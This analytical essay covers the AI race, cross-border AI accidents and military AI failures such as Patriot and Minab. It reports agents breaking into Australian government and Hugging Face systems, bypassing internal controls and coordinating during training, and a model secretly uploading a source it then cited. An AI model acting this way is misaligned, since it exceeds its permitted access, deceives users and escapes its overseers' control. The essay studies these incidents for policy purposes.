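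People who follow the company disagree about how much this matters. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, replies that earlier versions had always allowed for revision if other developers did not make similar commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. Anthropic gave up a promise about future models, which is good evidence that competition weakens commitments but much weaker evidence that competition has made current models more dangerous.

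### The argument for deregulation

American officials have openly cited competition as a reason for their AI policies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* records that President Trump responded to calls for a slowdown in September 2026 with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks as well as people. In 2025, Congress considered but did not pass a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that without the ban, the United States would lose the race to China.

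Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters hold that a country should give up safety rules because every month of extra speed does more for its security than the rules could. Abiri identifies three premises and disputes them all:

- **The lead will last.** Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country would be giving up lasting protection for a brief advantage.
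- **Safety rules slow innovation substantially.** Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. Much of the research concerns environmental regulation, where one review found that the effects on competitiveness were generally small.
- **Moving faster makes the country safer.** In Abiri's view, unregulated AI would first help a country's enemies with cyberattacks and disinformation, then with biological weapons, and could eventually escape human control.

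If every country drops its AI rules to get ahead, none gains a lasting lead. The paper's title, "Mutually Assured Deregulation," refers to this outcome.

Abiri's reply to the first premise could backfire, because a government that wants to be ahead at all times may decide that a short lead leaves no room for delay. The reply to the second also undermines the theory that racing erodes safety, since competitors have no reason to drop rules that don't slow them down. The third premise matters most, because a lead is worth having only if it averts more danger than getting it creates. Officials who call for speed rarely compare the two dangers.

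There is less evidence that China's government thinks this way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, although Abiri argues that the race limits regulation in both countries. China's government has also been willing to impose large costs on its technology companies. It broke up Alibaba during a crackdown between 2020 and 2023 that wiped trillions of dollars off share prices, according to Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*. Since 2023, the government has required security assessments for generative AI services that could influence public opinion.

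Neither fact proves that China puts safety ahead of competition. Abiri cites research arguing that the government used the crackdown to push companies towards core technologies, including AI. The security assessments cover political content as well as technical safety, so a chatbot could pass for reasons unrelated to its reliability.

### Bombers in the air

The Cold War provides a clearer case of a government accepting the risk of accidents because of a rival. For most of the 1960s, the United States kept B-52 bombers carrying hydrogen bombs in the air around the clock, so that a Soviet surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. In January 1966, one of these bombers collided with a tanker over Palomares, Spain. The conventional explosives in two of the bomber's four bombs went off on impact and scattered plutonium over the countryside. Two years later, another B-52 with four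 bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland, and contaminated the sea ice.

Both accidents polluted the territory of allies, who had much less say over the flights than Washington. But the United States ended the flights soon after the second crash, even though the Cold War continued. By then it also had missiles that could survive a first strike, so it gave up less by stopping than it would have in 1960. The case shows that a government under pressure can knowingly accept such risks, but not how often governments do so, since a programme that avoided accidents would be less well known.

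### When competition rewards reliability

Competition can also punish carelessness. Airlines compete fiercely, yet passengers expect them to be on time and not to crash. In Boston 25 News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Nick Reese, a former US Department of Homeland Security official, suggested judging AI by the same standard. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) reports an analyst's view that investors will pay for credibility on safety. Armed forces have an even stronger motive to test their equipment, because an army whose drones crash or attack the wrong targets will lose battles.

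This argument holds better for reliability than for safety. If one company's coding agent fails at 5% of its tasks and another's at 1%, customers will soon notice and switch. But suppose an agent does every task well and has a 1 in 10,000 chance per customer each year of breaking into somebody else's network. Almost all customers would see nothing wrong in a typical year, and the victim might not be a customer. Reese also observed that people tolerate serious failures in AI that they would never tolerate in airlines. Until that changes, the market will reward reliability less in AI than in aviation.

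Companies do sometimes limit a model's abilities or its release for safety. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot still released a much more capable model. The removal was a precaution against misuse and is little evidence of how the company handles accidents. Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model earlier that year because of the cybersecurity threat it posed, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

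OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is stronger evidence against the theory. One of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI suspected that Astra, a model in development, had reached the company's highest category of cyber risk. OpenAI paused work on Astra until it could meet stricter security standards. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company also stopped some training for two weeks and postponed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that it also added stricter isolation and monitoring.

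OpenAI did all this without waiting for its competitors. But it acted after an accident, and the delay was short enough that it still shared the lead with Anthropic in October. The episode shows that a leading company can pause for some weeks without falling behind, though pausing for a year would be much harder.

### The call for a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow the improvement of its most capable models. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. In 2023, Amodei had thought a slowdown made little sense, but he said that recent models had provided much more evidence of danger. In an essay described in Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly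 reduce the risk.

The assurance game predicts this, though it seems at first to contradict the idea that competitors want to race. A company that would slow down only if its rivals did has good reason to ask for a joint slowdown but little reason to begin one alone. OpenAI made the same point when it asked for international standards that month, partly to solve "collective action problems", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

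The steps each company took on its own are more informative. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, whatever its competitors did, and OpenAI said it would follow. OpenAI also postponed the public share sale it had planned for that year while it worked on safety. These steps required some sacrifice, though much less than a long delay to a new model would. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. It was also unclear whether competition law would let companies agree on a pace.

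The call also has less flattering explanations. Just Security's essay argues that large companies ask for regulation partly because friendly rules would raise their competitors' costs. Public pressure was also growing. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned days earlier, warning that the company and its rivals were racing to build systems they might not be able to control. Jon Benton, who had also left, said that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety". Their testimony is valuable because both had seen a company's decisions from the inside, but neither could know what that company would have spent on safety without competition.

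### Rival companies or rival states?

Rivalry between companies explains developers' conduct better than rivalry between states does. The clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks apply to competing developers from any country, and both companies' closest competitors are American. If China stopped developing AI, the American companies would still compete for the same customers and investors.

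Rivalry between states better explains why governments let this continue. The Just Security essay argues that most states fear overregulation more than underregulation, because strict rules might drive innovation elsewhere. Trump's objection to a slowdown is a stronger version of that fear. Abiri suspects that the fear is also convenient, since companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want a simple story. If so, Washington would have dropped or refused to adopt some of the same safety rules even without a Chinese rival.

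The difference matters because the United States could deal with the rivalry between its own companies without China's agreement. If it required the same tests of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, none of them could get ahead of the others by skipping those tests. Chinese developers would gain some ground in the meantime, so the American lead would limit how long the tests could take. Amodei's plan similarly begins with common safety standards among the leading companies and treats agreement with China as a later, harder step. Amodei argued that even a limit on how fast AI may improve itself would give up "relatively little strategic advantage" if it slowed progress from extremely fast to somewhat fast.

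## How do commercial AI systems cause accidents across borders?

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website while looking up spending on skin medicines. The agent was still in training, and OpenAI had not released it anywhere. Competition may make such accidents more likely by pushing companies to shorten tests, but a company without rivals could also define a goal too loosely or test a system in the wrong conditions.

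### Loose goals and unfamiliar conditions

A developer or user who sets a goal for an AI system can easily leave out a condition that seems too obvious to state. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a model that had worked out the answer to a question about the sizes of lakes. The user had asked for a source, so the model uploaded a file to the internet and cited it without telling the user it had put the file there. This satisfied the request as worded, because no one had specified that the source should already exist.

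A researcher who is denied access to an archive usually gives up or asks for permission. An AI agent with a browser, if told only to "find the figure", treats a refusal as another obstacle and can keep trying other routes and websites. It can reach a server in Canberra as easily as one in California.

An AI system with a well-stated goal can still fail in conditions that its developer never tested. Suppose an American company sells a system that reads use-by dates and removes old food from warehouses. It makes no mistakes in American tests, where 04/03 means April 3. In France the same label means March 4, so the system leaves the food in the warehouse for a month too long. It would misread 132 of the 365 dates in a year. But it would read 25/03 correctly, since there is no 25th month, so a trial using only labels from late in the month would show no errors.

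### One fault in many places

Suppose ten banks in ten countries use AI to screen payments, and each system wrongly blocks everything on one day in 1,000. If the systems fail independently, two or more will fail on the same day about once in 61 years, and a customer in trouble can usually turn to another bank. If all ten banks use the same model and the fault lies in the model, they will all fail together about once in three years, which is called correlated failure. Each bank is equally reliable in both cases, so a national regulator that tested only the bank in its own country would see no difference.

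Ordinary software has already caused accidents across borders. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals in many countries. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

### The flash crash of 2010

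Systems that work well alone can also cause an accident by reacting to each other. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, an American fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to a joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the company set its selling program to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

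The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. These programs soon began trading the contracts among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but together they bought only about 200 more than they sold. The seller's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. At 9% of volume, it would sell 900 contracts if 10,000 changed hands in a minute. If the same firms kept reselling contracts to each other until the volume reached 50,000, it would sell 4,500, even though no new buyers had arrived.

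The Dow Jones index fell about 9% below its previous close and recovered most of the loss within about 20 minutes. Some shares in sound companies briefly traded for a cent. Futures prices stopped falling after the Chicago exchange's computers automatically paused trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return.

Every program had followed its instructions, but the seller's goal was too loose. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that considered price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On May 6 the same number took about 20 minutes. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty in an American court to placing fake orders from London, and experts still disagree about how much those orders contributed to the crash. The programs followed fairly simple rules, so the crash shows what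 fast interaction between programs can do, but it is weak evidence of how often modern AI agents will interact badly.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will produce accidents however carefully people run them. Perrow, who had studied the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, classified systems by how complex their interactions are and how tightly their parts are coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last so quickly or rigidly that nobody can intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a mistake with exam papers can take weeks to fix without doing serious harm, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple. A nuclear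 plant is both complex and tightly coupled. In Perrow's theory, this makes accidents "normal", meaning inevitable in the long run, though they may be rare.

Perrow doubted that more safety devices would help much, since every device adds parts that can interact. He also thought managers of such systems face conflicting demands, because complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central rules.

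Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied by studying organisations that seemed to meet both demands. They chose US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power, where people run dangerous, complicated systems for years with very few serious accidents. On a carrier's deck, even a junior sailor who notices a hazard can stop a landing. These "high-reliability organisations" train constantly, keep spare people and equipment, and reward staff who report their own mistakes.

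Perrow could accept that good organisations have fewer accidents, and the Berkeley group never claimed that they have none. But in the Berkeley cases, an organisation could see most of the system and had the authority to stop it, and AI has no such organisation across borders. When an American company's agent enters an Australian server, the company can't see inside the server and the Australians can't see the agent's instructions.

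The pause in Chicago suggests loosening the coupling, a remedy that fits both theories. For example, a developer could make an agent wait for a person's approval before it changes anything on an outside server. The wait slows the agent, so a company in a race has a reason to remove it.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

OpenAI trains its models to find and interpret public information by giving them research questions on many subjects. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that one task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. OpenAI meant the model to use published statistics. The model was experimental and ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

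When the agent could not get the figures, it found a way into the non-public part of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the portal belongs to a government agency, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out emails and text messages, tabled in the Australian parliament, that trace the news of the breach almost hour by hour. The dates below are Australian, and it was still June 18 in the United States when the agent got in.

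| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11 | Staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| September 15 | Services Australia confirms the weakness, tells the national cyber agency and takes the portal offline | 88 |
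| September 19 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of the breach | 92 |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |

Both OpenAI and the Australian government were slow. The mailbox took tip-offs from the public, and Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that it attracted hoaxes. The prime minister's office did not hear of the email until eight days after staff had read it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister in early September without mentioning the breach, and a colleague later testified that Altman had not known about it.

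No evidence has emerged that the agent reached any patient's records. Albanese said the portal held non-sensitive information and the agent had also written files to an internal server, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern'* (2026). Deputy prime minister Richard Marles said the government had since published the information, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

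In its September 10 email, OpenAI initially reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and access keys. A September 18 briefing for the responsible minister repeated this, rated the breach "low impact" and identified no regulatory implications. Ten days later, OpenAI said that the model had retrieved credentials, internal files and aggregate statistics. The minister had therefore been misinformed about a break-in at her own agency, because the briefing relied on what the foreign company responsible knew or had chosen to disclose at the time.

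OpenAI also found activity on three other Australian government sites. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a model obtained system settings and logs. In Victoria, agents retrieved health survey statistics that may or may not have been public. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents failed to get past access controls and retrieved material that appears to have been public already.

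### Hugging Face and the earlier attempts

OpenAI found the Medicare breach because of a more serious one at Hugging Face in July, which its agents committed while trying to solve a test question. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that the agents had bypassed internal controls and coordinated their actions during training. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident five days after Hugging Face had made it public. OpenAI then searched its records for other victims and found the breaches of the Australian sites, which Australia's security agencies had not noticed.

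Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) reports that Transluce, an independent research lab, found more by studying the public traces that agents had left on a web-scanning service. In May and June, agents looking for ordinary data met errors on the sites of the University of New Mexico, the US statistics project Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and then probed those sites for weaknesses. Transluce saw no sign that the probing had succeeded, and it could link only the last two cases directly to agents that OpenAI had acknowledged as its own.

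The timing of the traces is more worrying than the damage. The earliest, from November 2025, are mostly simple lookups, and Transluce is less sure that they came from the same agents. By March 2026 an agent was working around access limits, and by May agents were probing defences. Transluce suspects that the agents learned this during training but cannot prove it. If Transluce is right, this was a small correlated failure, in which many copies of a model misbehaved in the same way on websites in several countries. Some of the agents' activity may not have been publicly visible, so Transluce could not rule out successful break-ins.

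Other developers have had similar accidents. Anthropic revealed in July that its agents had compromised the systems of at least three unnamed organisations. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot disclosed such incidents months after they happened. Moonshot is Chinese, which suggests that the problem is not limited to American companies.

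OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It said it had delayed to give a full account, but should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The company blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned and paused tool-based training for its most capable models. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary hearing on October 6 that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and so wrote to technical counterparts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that new real-time monitoring had since allowed OpenAI to alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours.

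The improvement supports the Berkeley researchers more than Perrow. Nobody foresaw that a question about skin medicines would lead to a break-in, which is the kind of surprise Perrow described. But the coupling was loose, since nothing else collapsed when the agent got in and OpenAI had weeks to notice. Better monitoring and a willingness to report bad news early could remove most of the delay in noticing such a break-in, though they might do little against a fault that spreads in seconds.

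### Which of the six functions failed?

The clearest failure was in notification, and no law had required OpenAI to give notice sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to tell the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. The United States does not generally require companies to report dangerous AI behaviour they discover, although members of Congress have introduced a bill. Australian privacy law requires notice of some data breaches, but only those involving personal information, and the duty falls on the organisation that held it. The channel for AI incidents that the American and Chinese presidents agreed to create would not have helped Australia either.

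On September 16, six days after its email to Services Australia, OpenAI published its own rules, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* reports that the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. More complex cases have no fixed deadline. Tom's Hardware points out that these include cases affecting a third party, so the framework sets no deadline for the accidents that other governments most need to hear about. Kwon has since said that OpenAI will notify affected parties at once, even if it does not fully understand what happened.

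A government that suffers an accident may also want to keep it quiet for a while. When ministerial staff read about the framework, they worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before the Australian government was ready. The security chief of Services Australia said he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing about the breach unless both sides consented. Secrecy can be sensible until a weakness is fixed, but it also prevents other governments from being warned that the same agents may have visited their websites.

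This accident happened during training and testing, so testing before use could not have prevented it, and a rule that applies only when a company releases a model would have come too late. Tests also tend to miss rare behaviour. OpenAI's review covered billions of training and evaluation runs. If an agent broke into a website in one run in ten million, a safety test of 10,000 runs would have a 0.1% chance of catching it, while two billion runs would produce about 200 break-ins.

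Without shared standards, OpenAI had to decide for itself what counted as an incident. In the spring, its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki. The Business Times reports that OpenAI officials knew about this and chose not to disclose it because the company did not consider it a security incident. Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI had been trying to invent a standard as it went along, and that society's representatives ought to make more of these decisions.

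Independent investigation was weak too. After the flash crash, American regulators could demand trading records from every firm and reconstruct events second by second, but Transluce had only what the agents had left in public. Australian officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI's engineers briefed them on September 22. Australia then ran a rapid review, but Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government has published only the review's 18 recommendations. Albanese suggested that the rest was withheld for national security reasons.

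The breach was too small to test compensation properly. Albanese called its direct consequences minor, though Australia had to close the portal, move the data and set up a taskforce. The Australian Federal Police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Australia had some informal leverage because OpenAI has agreed to be the main customer of a large data centre there that still needs clearance. A country without such a project might not have had a senior executive fly in to apologise.

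Albanese's government now plans to make AI companies report such incidents and to create a regulator that can penalise them. It intends to introduce the legislation in 2027, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The law would give Australia a right to prompt notice but would not oblige OpenAI to tell any other country.

### What incident databases can show

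Several databases try to record AI accidents systematically. The AI Incident Database relies on public reports, which people submit and editors check. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers news stories automatically. Both are useful for learning what can go wrong. An engineer about to give an AI agent internet access can look up what happened when others did so. Similar entries from several companies suggest a weakness in the technology more than in any one firm.

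These databases are much less useful for measuring how often accidents happen, because they include an accident only after someone notices it and makes it public. If there are 100 accidents every year, and the public hears of 10 in the first year and 30 in the second, the recorded yearly count triples although nothing has become more dangerous. The Medicare breach became public in September 2026 along with the other Australian cases. It would have been missing from any public count for June, July or August, and a chart based on publication dates would show a sudden jump three months after the events. Jumps also happen by chance. If serious accidents struck at random about once a week, a week with at least five of them would occur in roughly one year in six, without any common cause.

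A count of accidents is also hard to interpret without knowing how much people use AI. If accidents double while the number of tasks grows fourfold, each task has become half as risky, yet the public faces twice as much harm. Developers know how many tasks their agents perform but seldom publish the figure. OpenAI warned against using the six cases it released in September to judge how often its models misbehave. Until developers have to report both accidents and the total number of tasks, a rising count may mean more accidents, more use or better reporting.

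## How do military AI systems fail?

A company can test its software in a new setting before relying on it there, but an armed force cannot start a war to test its AI systems. Exercises come closest, though a real enemy may behave differently from the simulated one, and the crews know that nobody is trying to kill them. Real combat provides little data because wars are rare and each differs from the last. China's army, for example, has not fought a major war since 1979.

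Enemies also try to make these systems fail. In Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, says that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the enemy camouflages them. The article adds that Maven, the leading American targeting system, identifies objects correctly only about 60% of the time. An enemy who learns what the software recognises can change the camouflage, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

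Secrecy stops lessons from spreading. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, published only a short summary of its inquiry into the Patriot air-defence system and classified the rest. Engineers without a security clearance, including many who build similar systems elsewhere, cannot read the details.

### When approval becomes a formality

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes two symptoms: operators stop watching closely, and they do what the machine recommends without thinking. A more reliable machine can make this worse, because an operator who has seen it get 199 identifications right has little reason to suspect the 200th.

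Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets, of which 20 are wrong, and a reviewer who examines a target properly catches nine errors in ten. If reviewers examine every target, about two wrong targets get through. If they have time to examine only one target in ten and approve the rest unseen, about 18 get through, even though a person has still approved every strike.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, or about one every 86 seconds. Reviewing each target for an hour would have required 42 people working around the clock, while ten minutes per target would have required seven. Planners had compiled much of the list beforehand, so they did not have to do all the checking that day. But *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*, by Manson and Chang, quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of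 Life Institute, a group concerned with the risks of military AI, warning that targeting could become so fast that human decisions amount to a "rubber stamp".

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots down those it classifies as hostile. In 2003 its software applied fixed criteria and, unlike modern AI, did not learn from data. But its crews, like operators of AI now, had to decide when to overrule a machine that is usually right.

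During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But US Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of March 23. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent a signal asking the object to identify itself and got no reply. They fired, killing the pilot and navigator. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that several safeguards had failed, as the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains:

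- The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the signal, had a fault. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit.
- All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery's equipment did not have those codes loaded.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they knew little about other aircraft in the area.
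- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world instead of the threat from Iraq. A Tornado descending to land fitted them.
- Crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

The Ministry of Defence says the battery's crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley says they had less than ten seconds. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had followed the rules and blamed the transponder for the misidentification, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The longer British list of causes is more useful for preventing another accident, because transponders will fail again and crews must be able to avoid misidentifying aircraft when that happens.

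On April 2, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that one battery took the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also recorded it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each report made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command took more than 20 months to publish a summary of its findings.

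Both batteries relied on Patriot's software, so one flaw could mislead them at the same time, and their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. Central Command's summary did not explain why the operators mistook a plane for a missile, but Hawley reports that in earlier tests Patriot's software had misclassified objects in the air.

The Defense Science Board identified three wider shortfalls. The encrypted identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence units shared too little information. Patriot worked largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack but not a war with nine enemy missiles and 41,000 friendly flights. The two mistaken shootdowns amounted to about one in 20,000 friendly flights, but 18% of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the whole war. If those units had faced 900 missiles, the same two mistakes would have made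 up about 0.2% of their engagements. A test that simulated a heavy attack could therefore have made the system look far safer than it proved in Iraq.

Hawley described how the Army had got into this position. Developers did not fully fix the misclassification that testers had found, and the warning never reached crews' training or procedures. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 strengthened the crews' trust in it. Training consisted largely of routine drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key posts. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air. The Army's own testers had found the central fault years earlier, whereas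 Perrow's theory of normal accidents concerns interactions that nobody foresaw.

The Army updated the Patriot software, began to revise its training and tried out a larger coordination centre, so that two people in a van would no longer have to decide whether to fire. The head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended a transponder check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. But when the Army tested the new software, friendly-fire errors like those in Iraq were still far too common. Hawley writes that the request to release the software mostly ignored the problems with crews and training.

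Friendly fire remains a danger. In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters, and all six crew members ejected safely, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* suggests that a Patriot system was responsible. But Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* cites initial findings that a Kuwaiti fighter fired the missiles, in which case Patriot's software was not involved.

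### The strike on a school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), though other counts differ somewhat. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation said some staff knew within hours that American missiles had hit the school.

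The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that the school had its own walls and entrances by 2017, and brightly painted walls and a football pitch in 2018. It also had a website, but American targeting records still listed the site as military.

The Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data, including satellite images and drone video, to help staff choose targets and coordinate attacks. It also uses Anthropic's model Claude. In earlier wars, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven helped them do much of that work in several minutes. The Minab site was entered into Maven with its outdated label and became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

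The officials described several missed chances to catch the error. One analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The people choosing targets in 2026 may never have seen this warning, although journalists have described warnings as ignored. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the teams that look for risks to civilians by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the site. Some of Central Command's staff also expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, for reasons that are unclear.

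That expectation is the best evidence of automation bias at Minab. People can rely too much on a machine by obeying its recommendation, as the Patriot crews did, or by assuming it would have flagged any problem. But the wrong label existed before Maven processed it, and staff working from a paper list might have bombed the school too. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that no reporting shows an AI system deciding on its own to attack the school. Central Command head Admiral Brad Cooper has said that humans make the final decisions about what to strike.

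Some former officers go further and say AI was not to blame. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports their view that analysts missed changes in the satellite images that AI might have caught, and that the site probably came from a list people had compiled over decades. Their view fits the later account of the outdated label but does not explain why so few people checked the label. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, some of whom may want to protect a programme or shift the blame.

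Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it gave Maven the ability to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, which has already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. Such a check was therefore technically possible, but nobody has shown that it would have caught the error at Minab.

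Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Manson and Chang that he did not know what role Claude had played, because the company cannot see exactly how the military uses its models. He believed that a human had made the final decision and that the use had not broken Anthropic's policies. If Claude did contribute to the error, Anthropic may lack the information to prevent it from happening again.

In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation into the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Officials told Bloomberg, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that by September the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. The Pentagon had still not released the findings by November 26, when O'Connor (2026) reviewed the case in *How Trump's Iran war was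 betrayed by AI*.

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and said that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the report is not binding. After the Tornado accident, the US Army shared witness statements with British investigators, who could then trace the causes in detail. A country at war is unlikely to share such evidence with its enemy, so the victims' government has little chance of learning why a strike went wrong.

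### How armed forces test these systems

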